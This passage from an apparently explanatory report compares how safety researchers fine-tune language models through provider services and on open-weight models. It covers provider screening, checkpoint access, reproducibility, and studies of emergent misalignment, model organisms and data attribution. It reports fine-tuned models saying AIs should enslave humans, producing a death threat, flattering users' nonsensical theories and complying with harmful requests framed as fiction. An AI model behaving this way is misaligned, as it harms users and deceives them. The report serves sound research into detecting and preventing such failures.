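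OpenAI's privacy terms, as recorded in July 2026 by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents, allow employees to look at API data to provide engineering support, investigate suspected abuse and comply with the law. They also allow OpenAI to run automated classifiers over any business data it receives. The exchange about industrial photographs is an example of employee access. After wguo6358 posted the job's identifier, the apparent staff member found the training file and, with permission to reply in public, listed the positions of 12 examples to check.

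Microsoft doesn't pass training data to OpenAI, even when the customer is fine-tuning an OpenAI model. Microsoft's reviewers can read prompts and answers only if its monitoring system has flagged them or they are part of a suspicious pattern. Customers can apply for an exemption from human review, but automated review may continue.

AWS has the shortest retention period. It uses training data only for the customer's job and doesn't store it afterwards, according to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*. It also doesn't let people read customers' prompts to Bedrock models or the models' responses, according to *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. But AWS warns that a fine-tuned model can still reproduce some of its training data, and advises customers to remove confidential information before fine-tuning.

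### Keeping the data on the researcher's machine

Researchers who train a model locally can keep the data on their own computer, and no company screens the data or tests the finished model. Fraser and colleagues trained their open-weight models on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and could use any dataset they chose. Researchers who rent a processor from a cloud company give up some privacy, because their files are on the company's hardware.

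Managed training services also require researchers to send their data to the provider. With Fireworks AI's training API, for example, researchers convert text into tokens on their own machines and send the tokens in batches to the company's processors. Anyone with the model's tokeniser can turn the tokens back into text, so this doesn't keep the data secret.

AWS's warning that models can reproduce training data also applies to locally trained models, and can matter more for them. If a researcher publishes an adapter trained on confidential records, anyone who downloads it can try to extract those records, and the researcher can't recall the copies. A customer using a provider's service can at least delete the model. Researchers who train locally are also responsible for keeping a deliberately harmful model away from other people.

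### How the checks affect experiments

A provider's checks influence which results researchers can publish. A researcher who wants to test whether training on threats makes a model hostile in other ways may be unable to train the model. If they remove the examples that the provider objects to, they test milder data than they intended. OpenAI suggests in its guide that customers whose models fail use the failed categories to decide what to improve in a new round of training. This makes sense for a company building a product, but a researcher making a model organism may be trying to produce the behaviour that failed the test.

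Blocking the worst models can also bias an average. If $H$ is the harmfulness of a model after a training run, and the provider releases only models with $H$ at or below some limit $c$, the researcher measures

$$\mathbb{E}[H \mid H \le c] \le \mathbb{E}[H]$$

Suppose five runs with different seeds produce harmfulness scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the provider blocks every model that scores above 0.35. The researcher can test only the first three and gets an average of 0.2, while the true average is 0.3. Reporting the two blocked runs would warn readers about the gap, but neither the readers nor the researcher could calculate its size.

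The checks don't block all research on harmful training. OpenAI's service accepted the insecure code that Betley and colleagues used as training data, and returned models that gave plainly misaligned answers.

### Fraser and colleagues' comparison

Fraser and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada ran into several of these problems in June 2025, during a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. They wanted to know how consistent safety measurements are after ordinary, harmless fine-tuning.

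They first trained two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, on Dolly and a similar public dataset, Alpaca. They used versions of both datasets without safety-related questions and cut Alpaca to 14,624 pairs to match Dolly. They trained each model on each dataset with five seeds, using LoRA and a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs, for a total of 100 checkpoints. Another 50 came from the runs in which Llama trained on its own answers.

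They tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests with ten in each of 44 categories, including insults, terrorism and unqualified medical advice. The harmfulness score is the share of requests that a model fulfils, as judged by another language model. In earlier tests, that judge agreed well with human annotators, with a kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

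Fine-tuning made both models substantially more harmful on both datasets, and further epochs either raised the harmfulness score or left it about the same. Llama was much less harmful after training on its own answers than after training on human-written ones. This suggests that most of the damage came from the new content, even though it was harmless, rather than from the training process itself.

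The amount of damage varied between runs that differed only in their seed. In the most extreme case, after four epochs on Dolly, Llama fulfilled about 321 requests with one seed (a score of 0.73) and 361 with another (0.82). Random sampling of the answers may account for some of the gap, but it alone would typically spread five scores at this level by less than 0.05. A researcher who trained one model with a new safety method and one without could easily mistake a difference between seeds for a benefit of the method.

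A higher score didn't always mean more toxic answers. Fraser and colleagues also measured the toxicity of the models' answers to requests for hate speech, defined as the probability that a reader would find the text toxic. Mistral's answers became more toxic on average after training on Dolly. Llama's average toxicity changed less, even though it fulfilled more unsafe requests overall. In one case, Llama answered a request for political insults with a bland remark about the economy, which the judge counted as fulfilling the request.

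### The GPT-4o-mini results

Fraser and colleagues then repeated part of the study on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. A run cost $37.95 on Dolly and $17.42 on Alpaca, which contains less text, so they varied the seed only on Alpaca. At those prices, five Alpaca runs and one Dolly run cost about $125. Because OpenAI keeps only the last three checkpoints, they couldn't examine the model as it was after the first or second epoch.

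This time, GPT-4o-mini fulfilled fewer unsafe requests after training on either dataset than before. Its average harmfulness score across the five Alpaca seeds was also below the original model's, though the scores varied widely. But some of its answers were worse. After training on Dolly, the model produced a death threat and a crude sexual insult, and Fraser and colleagues saw nothing like this from the original.

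The researchers suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during training or when the model answers, but they couldn't tell whether these or the training data had lowered the score. OpenAI's evaluation of the finished model can't explain the drop by itself, because it only determines whether customers may use the model and doesn't change its answers. OpenAI might mix safety examples into customers' data, or filter the answers of fine-tuned models more strictly than those of the original. Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini may respond to Dolly and Alpaca differently from the two smaller models. With an open-weight model, researchers could test these explanations separately, since they would control the training data and any filter.

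OpenAI's monitoring also interfered with the testing. Partway through, the company emailed Fraser and colleagues to warn that it had flagged their account for political campaigning. The cause was almost certainly the ten SORRY-Bench questions that ask a model to promote political beliefs. The researchers couldn't resolve the matter before their deadline, so they dropped those questions and compared the seeds on the remaining 430. Leaving out ten questions can shift a score by at most 10/440, or about 0.02, too little to explain a large difference between models. But they could no longer compare the seeds on political content.

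Hidden safeguards of this kind are more likely to conceal harm than to create it. When a fine-tuned GPT-4o responds that AIs should enslave humans, the safeguards have apparently failed to prevent it, so the result is still good evidence that the training did damage. If a dataset does no visible harm to a closed model, the data may be harmless or the provider may have compensated for their effects. Fraser and colleagues therefore recommend open models for systematic comparisons, though they add that relying on them could become a problem if the performance gap between open and closed models grows large.

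### Why providers check, and the exceptions they make

Fraser and colleagues call OpenAI's checks "appropriate and responsible steps" for any company that offers fine-tuning, and don't think OpenAI should drop them. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards of closed models as well as open-weight ones. A provider also can't easily distinguish a safety researcher from a customer who actually wants a harmful model, since both may upload the same file. More detailed error messages would help that customer as well as the researcher.

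Providers could deal with this by checking who their customers are and relaxing the rules for those they trust, and some already do so in limited ways. The apparent OpenAI employee in the image thread said that customers at a high enough "trust tier" may train on pictures of people. Since October 2025, Amazon has let organisations with approved business uses adjust content moderation for its Nova Lite and Nova Pro models, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025). These organisations can change settings for safety, sensitive content, fairness and security, but not the controls that protect children and privacy.

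These exceptions are of limited use to researchers studying harmful training. Amazon's announcement concerns sensitive material that businesses need to process or generate, and customers apply through their account managers. Microsoft's exemption from human review affects who reads the prompts and answers, but the thresholds for training data and finished models are the same for every customer. Outside special research partnerships, a researcher whose dataset fails Microsoft's screening has to change the data or train a different model elsewhere.

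## What can be observed during and after training

OpenAI gives its fine-tuning customers a few metrics and a log for each run, then a finished model to prompt. These customers mostly learn only that a model's behaviour has changed. Researchers who train locally can study when and how it changes, because they can pause a run at any step, copy the model, test the copy and examine its weights and activations.

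### What OpenAI returns

While a job runs, the customer can check its status and read a log of events, including safety check results. Each saved checkpoint comes with a step number and up to three pairs of loss and accuracy figures, according to OpenAI's *List checkpoints*. One pair covers the training data, and the other two cover validation data, which the customer has held back from training. Accuracy is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly. Customers can also connect an OpenAI job to Weights & Biases, a service that plots figures from training runs.

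*OpenAI finetuning metrics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the loss and accuracy OpenAI reports include two tokens beyond the visible answer, one of them probably a marker for the end of the text. The researchers worked this out by training models on sets of two, three, five and six colours. Suppose every answer is a single token, picked at random from two colours. No model can guess right more than half the time, so the accuracy should be 50% and the loss $\log 2$, or about 0.69. With two extra tokens that the model always gets right, the accuracy becomes $(0.5 + 1 + 1)/3$, or 83%, and the loss $0.69/3$, or 0.23. A researcher who didn't know about the extra tokens might think the model had found a pattern in random data. For answers as long as a typical piece of code, two tokens make little difference.

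Loss and accuracy also measure only how well the model has learned the training task. If the validation loss falls during a run on insecure code, the model is getting better at writing insecure code, but the loss doesn't show whether the model has started to say that AIs should enslave humans. Finding out requires prompting the model at that stage of training.

OpenAI saves checkpoints only at the ends of epochs, and at most three per run, so a one-epoch run leaves only the final model. Betley and colleagues, Schreiber and Goldstein, and Costa and Vicente all trained for one epoch on insecure code. Training for three epochs would give three checkpoints, but GPT-4o becomes misaligned during the first epoch, before the earliest checkpoint is saved.

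In local training, the researcher can save a checkpoint after any step. With LoRA, each checkpoint is a small adapter, so hundreds of them take little storage. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B in three phases of about 700 steps each and saved a checkpoint every five steps, roughly 420 in total. The researcher can also record the gradients at each step and the model's activations, which are the numbers each layer produces while the model processes a text.

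### When misalignment appears in open-weight models

Schreiber and Goldstein used checkpoints to find out whether a model learns its narrow task before it becomes misaligned. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models of 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, with secure code as the control. For the open-weight models, they saved about eight checkpoints per run. They say they saved one every five steps, but most of the steps they list are multiples of four.

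They measured two things at each checkpoint. The first was alignment, which they tested with their 240 unfinished sentences on eight topics, including deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, scored the completions from 0 to 10. They counted a model as emergently misaligned if its insecure version scored significantly lower than its secure version. This comparison controls for the damage that any training on code might do.

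They also measured how much of the task the model had learned:

$$\text{progress} = \frac{C_{\text{start}} - C_{\text{now}}}{C_{\text{start}} - C_{\text{end}}} \times 100\%$$

Here $C$ is a score for the security of the model's code on held-out examples. If the whole run lowers the score from 80 to 20 and a checkpoint scores 24, the score has fallen by 56 of the 60 points, so the model's progress is 93%.

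Two of the 12 open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both seeds, and three more did with only one. For each of these seven runs of about 40 steps, the table gives the last checkpoint at which the insecure version was not significantly worse than the secure one, and how much of the task the model had learned by then.

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
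| Qwen3-235B | step 24, 96.6% learned | step 12, 75.1% learned |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | step 8, 93.3% learned | step 8, all learned |
| Llama-3.1-70B | no significant misalignment | step 28, 87.2% learned |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | no significant misalignment | step 32, all learned |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | no significant misalignment | step 36, 98.5% learned |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs, stopping at the safe checkpoint would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from overtraining and is avoidable.

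Misalignment appeared late relative to task learning, but not always late in the run. DeepSeek-V3.1 was safe only for the first fifth of its training, by which point it had learned nearly all of the task. The averages come from seven runs, four of them from two models. "Safe" means that the test detected no significant difference, so it could have missed a small one. Schreiber and Goldstein searched backwards from the end of each run and took the first checkpoint that passed, so one noisy measurement could make misalignment seem to start later than it did.

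A model that passes at its safe step may still be easy to push into misbehaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the two consistently affected models hostile system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's message). When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the version trained on secure code and 74% for the version fully trained on insecure code. In Qwen3-235B, three hostile prompts produced rates of 43–48% in the early-stopped version, 52–53% in the fully trained one and 21–27% in the secure one. Early stopping seems to have prevented most of the misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but mainly hidden it in Qwen3-235B.

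Stopping early worked somewhat better for truthfulness. In 13 runs, the model scored significantly worse on TruthfulQA, a public test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, after training on insecure code. Early stopping would have avoided this in 11 of them. In the other two, truthfulness began to fall when the model had learned only 5.9% and 0% of the task, respectively.

### Medical advice and the limits of early stopping

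The results were much worse when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned almost immediately. One model had no safe checkpoint, and the others had their last safe checkpoint between steps 1 and 4. This time the researchers measured progress by how far the training loss had fallen. At the safe checkpoints, the loss had fallen by an average of only 38.6% of its total drop, and no model had reached 90%.

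One likely reason is that the training data resembled the test. A model that has learned to give reckless medical advice will probably do badly on sentences about safety and harm even if it hasn't generalised very far. Truthfulness is less closely related to the training data, and it held up for longer. It fell in seven of the 12 models, and four of those had made at least 90% of their progress by the last safe checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein report this as four out of six because they exclude the one that had no safe checkpoint.

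In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also report less hopeful results. They trained Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-4 on several harmful datasets and found that misalignment mostly rose as the training loss fell. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, but found no run that learned the data at least as well as another run and stayed clearly better aligned.

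This fits the medical result. It doesn't quite contradict the result for insecure code, because a model's loss can keep falling after the way it writes code has stopped changing. But it suggests that early stopping works best when the harmful task is very different from the behaviour people are worried about, and bad advice is closer to that behaviour than insecure code is.

### What the GPT-4o result leaves open

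Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't do the same analysis for GPT-4o. They tried to create checkpoints by splitting the training data into pieces and training on one piece after another, since OpenAI lets customers start a new job from a model they have already fine-tuned. Small pieces produced no measurable change, and large ones skipped the part of training the researchers wanted to see. With pieces of 100 examples, their dataset would have needed 54 jobs, each with its own safety evaluation. Each new job may also restart the learning-rate schedule, so the chain of jobs might not match a single run.

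Training GPT-4o at 0.03 times the default learning rate reduced the gap in alignment between the secure and insecure versions from 2.38 points to 0.56, or by 76.5%, while the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. GPT-4o can therefore learn to write insecure code almost as well as at the default rate, with much less misalignment.

This doesn't show when the misalignment appears in an ordinary run. It might appear suddenly after the model has learned the task, as Schreiber and Goldstein suspect, and the slow run might have ended before that point. Or it might grow steadily from the first step, but more slowly than the coding skill, so that less of it had developed by the end of the slow run. Both explanations fit the gaps of 2.38 after the normal run and 0.56 after the slow one. A lower learning rate might also lead the model to a different solution that it would never pass through at the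 normal rate, although Zhang and colleagues' failure to find such a solution in Qwen2.5-32B is weak evidence against this.

Schreiber and Goldstein estimate that they could remove 95–100% of GPT-4o's misalignment if they had checkpoints. They extrapolate this from DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, but the safe steps for those models ranged from 8 to 24, and their early-stopped versions reacted very differently to hostile prompts. A few checkpoints from within GPT-4o's first epoch would be much better evidence, but only OpenAI could provide them.

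### Measuring what happens inside a model

Checkpoints let a researcher test behaviour more often, but they don't explain it. One explanation for emergent misalignment is that a language model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and harmful training shifts it from its usual assistant character towards a darker one. Costa and Vicente propose that harmful training also damages the model's ability to keep its characters apart, which they call persona-model collapse.

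Costa and Vicente first tested this through behaviour, in two GPT and two Qwen models. Each model answered 30 questions about morality, on a scale from 0 to 5, while playing each of 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. They asked each character every question ten times, which gave 30,000 answers per model. The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers. This rose to 48% after training on secure code and 73% after insecure code. The answers also became less consistent when the same character got the same question again. Their measure of consistency fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning in general.

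To check whether GPT-4o had simply become worse at following the questionnaire's instructions, they also asked it to look up numbers in a small table, using the same answer format. All three versions got 300 out of 300 right. All of these experiments required only prompts.

The researchers needed the weights to look for a matching change inside a model, so they did this part only in Qwen3-235B. They gave it short prompts describing 1,000 characters and recorded its activations at the last token of the prompt, after each of its 94 layers. At each layer, this gives 4,096 numbers per character, which can be treated as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. If the model represents the characters as differing in many ways, the 1,000 points should spread out in many directions.

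Costa and Vicente measured this with the participation ratio:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is an eigenvalue of the points' covariance matrix and equals the points' variance along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Suppose there are three directions, with variances of 4, 1 and 1. The sum is 6 and the sum of squares is $16 + 1 + 1 = 18$, so the participation ratio is $36/18 = 2$. The points vary in three directions, but one direction dominates, so the effective number of directions is only two. If the variances were 2, 2 and 2, the ratio would be $36/12 = 3$, and if all the variance lay in one direction, it would be 1.

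The participation ratio stays the same if every point moves the same distance in the same direction, because variance depends only on distances from the average. It also stays the same if all those distances grow by the same factor. Doubling them, for example, turns the variances into 16, 4 and 4, which gives $576/288$, still 2. So if harmful training had only pushed every character the same distance in a dark direction, the ratio wouldn't have changed.

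At the last layer, the ratio for the insecure version was 10.5% below that of the original Qwen3-235B. The secure version accounts for about 3.5 points of this, which leaves about 7 points that may be due to the insecure code. Across all 94 layers, the average difference between the two versions was only 0.52 points.

This is modest support for the theory. The effect is clear only in the final layers, and Costa and Vicente trained one model per condition. Their error bands come from resampling the characters and don't show how much the participation ratio would vary with another training seed. Qwen3-235B is also poorly suited to this test, because even training on secure code cut the coherence of its answers by more than half. GPT-4o stayed coherent and would suit the test better, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate its participation ratio.

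Internal measurements can also be misleading. Earlier researchers had reported that a LoRA adapter turns sharply in a new direction around the time a model becomes misaligned. Rao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They used an adapter of rank 1, so they could follow a single vector $v_t$ through the run, and measured how sharply it turned with

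$$\cos\left(v_{t-5} - v_t,\; v_{t+5} - v_t\right)$$

This value is $-1$ if the vector keeps moving in a straight line and $+1$ if it turns back on itself. The vector turned suddenly at around step 200 of the first phase but not in the later phases, and overall its turns didn't consistently match changes in the model's behaviour.

Differences in answer length also distorted Rao and colleagues' behavioural results. The safe answers in the training data were initially much longer than the risky ones, and about 40 safe examples seemed to be enough to realign the model, which then stayed aligned even through the second round of risky advice. After Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

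### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

A researcher who fine-tunes a model knows what was in the fine-tuning data, but the model may have picked up a behaviour from its developer's earlier training. The researcher also needs the developer's data and checkpoints to trace such a behaviour. In September 2026 Ai2, a non-profit institute that makes the fully open Olmo models, described how the interpretability company Goodfire had used the institute's published materials to do this. These include Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3, along with checkpoints from before and after preference training, the training recipes and a standard set of tests.

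*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes how Goodfire's researchers tried to predict what a model would learn from preference pairs before training on them. They ran the preferred and dispreferred answers through the model and recorded its activations. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, broke these activations down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts such as refusal or religion. The researchers grouped features that tend to appear together, sorted the preference pairs by topic, and checked whether each feature group appeared more often in the preferred answers than in the dispreferred ones.

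For a topic $B$ and a group of features $R$, their score is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{i \in B}[u_i] - \mathbb{E}_{i \notin B}[u_i]$$

where $u_i$ measures how much more the features in $R$ appear in the preferred answer of pair $i$ than in the dispreferred one. Suppose that for prompts framed as fiction, refusal features appear in 10% of preferred answers and 60% of dispreferred ones, so the average $u_i$ is $-0.5$. If the average for all other prompts is $+0.1$, then $\Delta = -0.6$, and one would expect training to make the model refuse less often when a request is framed as fiction.

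Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model and compared its behaviour before and after. Their predictions for broad groups of features accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the features changed ($R^2 = 0.9$). For behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt, which are often rare in the data, the figure was 58%.

Training on the real preference data improved general performance but made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* traces this partly to pairs in which a user presents a dangerous request as part of a story, the preferred answer complies, and the dispreferred one refuses. When asked for details of an illegally modified handgun for a thriller, the model refused before preference training and tried to help afterwards. The most reliable remedy was to reduce the training reward in proportion to how strongly an answer showed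 the unwanted concept. In tests on two Olmo and two Llama models, this was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones.

The method also found behaviours that few people would think to test for. One cluster of prompts asked for stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The preferred answers told the story in detail and the dispreferred ones were refusals, and the trained model readily wrote such stories. From another cluster, the model learned to praise users for nonsensical physics theories, although its general tendency to flatter had hardly changed.

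Goodfire sells a product based on these tools, and Ai2 has an interest in showing that its open models are useful, so the work's limits deserve attention. Of four context-specific behaviours, including the physics flattery, the best intervention significantly reduced only one, the habit of inventing web links. Most of the detailed experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers trained on Ai2's data. Many of the results therefore depended on Ai2's open data and recipes but not on Olmo's weights.

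Even when researchers can predict a change, they have to alter the data and train again to prove which examples caused it. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* describes an experiment on OLMo 2 7B that used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to flag preference pairs that seemed to teach compliance with harmful requests. Retraining without those pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%, and swapping their preferred and dispreferred answers instead reduced it by 78%.

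Not every behaviour has such a clear source. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that many broad behaviours appeared even when Olmo 3 7B was trained on narrow slices of its data, such as coding examples alone. The researchers suspect that almost any training shifts the model into acting like an assistant, which brings the behaviours with it. The main exception was refusal. Goodfire's clearest successes also concern refusal, so they may not be typical of what tracing can do.

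Open checkpoints are also useful for building model organisms. With a provider's API, a researcher can add a flaw only to a finished model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) started from a version of OLMo 2 1B saved before preference training and mixed quirks, such as a habit of mentioning Italian food, into 1–3% of the preference examples. It also added the same quirks to the finished model by ordinary fine-tuning, and found that interpretability results depended strongly on the training method. Tools that find a flaw added at the end may therefore be worse at finding one that a model acquired during its original training.

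### Is testing behaviour enough?

Much of the evidence supports the objection that a model's behaviour is what matters and that anyone can measure it by prompting the model through an API. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by asking GPT-4o questions. Costa and Vicente's questionnaires support their theory more strongly than their participation ratios do, and Rao and colleagues learned that an internal signal was unreliable only by comparing it with behaviour.

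Schreiber and Goldstein's result on timing is also purely behavioural. They asked models to finish sentences and write code, and did not examine activations. But they needed about eight versions of each model, and had only one of GPT-4o. Researchers who study only behaviour therefore still need checkpoints to find out when it changes.

A behavioural test can miss misalignment that its questions don't cover. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful answers in three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). Misalignment spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks. For example, models trained on harmful tutoring were much more misaligned on tutoring prompts than models trained on harmful critiques.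 A test that asks only for advice, even on 20 subjects, might therefore miss a good deal of misalignment.

An API customer can fix this by asking more kinds of questions, but they have to know which kinds to try. No one at Ai2, for example, would have thought to test for stories about dying fish. Internal measurements can help them choose. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation in how well aligned its answers were afterwards.

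Behaviour can help to decide between explanations. When Costa and Vicente told the original models to play toxic characters, the models gave low ratings to care and fairness. Most of the models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, rated almost everything highly, which suggests that they had not simply adopted a toxic character. However, persona-model collapse is a theory about how a model represents characters internally, and those internal representations remain untested for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

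## Whether the same run gives the same result

Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, and two tests of one model can produce different scores, for four reasons. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. Computers round numbers, and the rounding can vary between runs. The software or the starting model may change from one month to the next. Finally, a model generates its words partly at random when researchers test it.

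| Source of difference | What a provider's customer can fix | What a local researcher can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices in training | The training file and one seed | The data order and every random number |
| Rounding | Nothing | Nearly everything on one machine, at some cost in speed |
| Changes to the software or model | The dated version of the starting model | All of it, by keeping copies |
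| Sampling during testing | The temperature and, on some services, a seed | The temperature, the seed and the batch size |

Temperature sets how random a model's choice of words is. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable token.

### What a seed controls

A seed can fix the random choices in a run because the computer calculates its "random" numbers from the seed. The same seed in the same generator gives the same sequence of numbers. In a LoRA run, the training program typically uses this sequence to shuffle the examples and to set the starting values of the matrix $A$.

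Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job*, the reference page for an OpenAI-style API on the company's own service, says that jobs with the same seed and settings "should produce the same results, but may differ in rare cases". It doesn't explain which random choices the seed fixes or how rare the exceptions are. A customer could check whether a result repeats by training the same job twice with one seed and comparing the two models, but would have to pay for both runs. The GPT-4o-mini runs by Fraser and colleagues don't test whether the same seed gives the same result, because they used a different seed for each job and reshuffled the training file beforehand.

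*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) also explains that the same seed yields different random numbers on an Apple GPU, an Nvidia GPU and an ordinary processor. Even on one Nvidia GPU, the numbers depend on how the program divides the work. Moving from four GPUs to eight can also change the order of the training data, because conventional software gives each GPU its own share of the data to read.

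Donaghy and colleagues solved the first problem by calculating each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the numbers are the same on any hardware. They solved the second by fixing the sequence of training text before dividing it among the GPUs. Few fine-tuning programs do either, so a researcher who reports only "seed 42" may not give others enough information to recreate the run.

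### Why the order of additions matters

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it gets 1004, rounds this to 1000, and loses the other two 4s in the same way. If it adds the numbers in two pairs and then combines the results, it gets a different total:

$$((1000 \oplus 4) \oplus 4) \oplus 4 = 1000, \qquad (1000 \oplus 4) \oplus (4 \oplus 4) = 1000 \oplus 8 = 1010$$

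Here $\oplus$ means addition followed by rounding. The exact answer is 1012, so both totals are wrong, but by different amounts. Real hardware has the same problem on a smaller scale. The common bfloat16 format stores only two or three significant digits, although GPUs usually add at higher precision before they round.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed in September 2025 that the order of additions can depend on how many requests a server handles together. When the batch of requests is large, each of the GPU's many cores can do whole sums by itself, from left to right. When the batch is small, some cores would sit idle, so the program may split each sum among several cores and combine the parts at the end. The same prompt can therefore produce one total when the server is busy and a different one when it is quiet. Customers can't see or control how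 busy the server is.

Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU and got exactly the same result every time. The result changed only when the batch size did. Many engineers had blamed differing results on cores that finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that this isn't the cause when a model generates text.

These differences are usually tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

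After the company rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix makes generation slower. On one GPU, a smaller Qwen model took 42 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with an improved version of the new software, about 62% longer than the 26 seconds it took with the ordinary software. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, have since cut the slowdown to about 34%. Researchers who run models locally can install such software themselves, but a provider's customers have to wait for the provider to install it.

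### Making training repeatable

Training is harder to repeat exactly than text generation because one of its steps depends on the order in which GPU cores finish, which can vary unpredictably. Many programs use a method called FlashAttention to calculate gradients for attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the others. Its usual version lets cores add their results to a shared total as they finish, so two runs with the same seed on the same GPU can produce slightly different weights.

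FlashAttention also has a deterministic mode, which makes the cores add in a fixed order. *DASH* (2026) reports that this mode can reduce training speed by up to 37.9%, and introduces a schedule that makes the deterministic gradient calculation up to 1.28 times as fast. The extra time is probably acceptable for a small LoRA run.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, rounding can also change the training data. The model trains on its own attempts, so one different token early in an attempt can lead to a different answer and a different score. Often, one program generates the attempts and another trains the model, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, this mismatch made a model's reward collapse partway through training. Training went smoothly when the company made the two sets of probabilities identical, and a standard statistical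 correction also prevented the collapse.

Since then, *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) has presented a method that gives identical results however many GPUs share a model's calculations, and *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) has addressed the same problem for reinforcement learning.

Donaghy and colleagues have gone furthest, pretraining a 1.6-billion-parameter model so that anyone can repeat a training step on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary CPU and get exactly the same numbers. To do this, they had to fix the order of every sum, force all machines to round in the same places, and treat extremely small numbers as zero, because Apple's GPUs do. Researchers who fine-tune a Qwen or Llama model with standard software don't get this reproducibility automatically.

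Open weights do not guarantee identical fine-tuning results. Two researchers can start from the same weights, use the same data and seed, and still get different models because they trained on different GPUs.

Most safety studies don't need identical runs. A rounding difference, like a new seed, sends training along a slightly different path, so a finding that holds across several seeds will probably survive a change of GPU. Exact repetition is most useful for finding causes. If a researcher can reproduce a run exactly and then changes only the learning rate, that change must have caused any difference in the new model. But this shows the effect only for that seed, and it might be larger or smaller with another.

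### When the model changes behind its name

A provider can change a model without changing its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Such changes can be large. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of recognising prime numbers on which the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between March and June 2023.

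All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer dated or numbered versions, which are safer to use than a general model name. But none lets outsiders verify that the version named is the one answering a request. A provider can also change the system prompt, a filter or the numerical precision without changing the weights. Setting a seed doesn't protect against any of this, because it only reduces the randomness of whichever model is running.

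Providers sometimes change a model's behavior by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The bugs went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Fine-tuning results also depend on the provider's training software, which the name of the starting model doesn't identify. Fraser and colleagues named a dated starting model, gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, but if OpenAI changed its default learning rate or added a safety step, the same file, seed and model name could produce a different result.

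### Testing whether a model has changed

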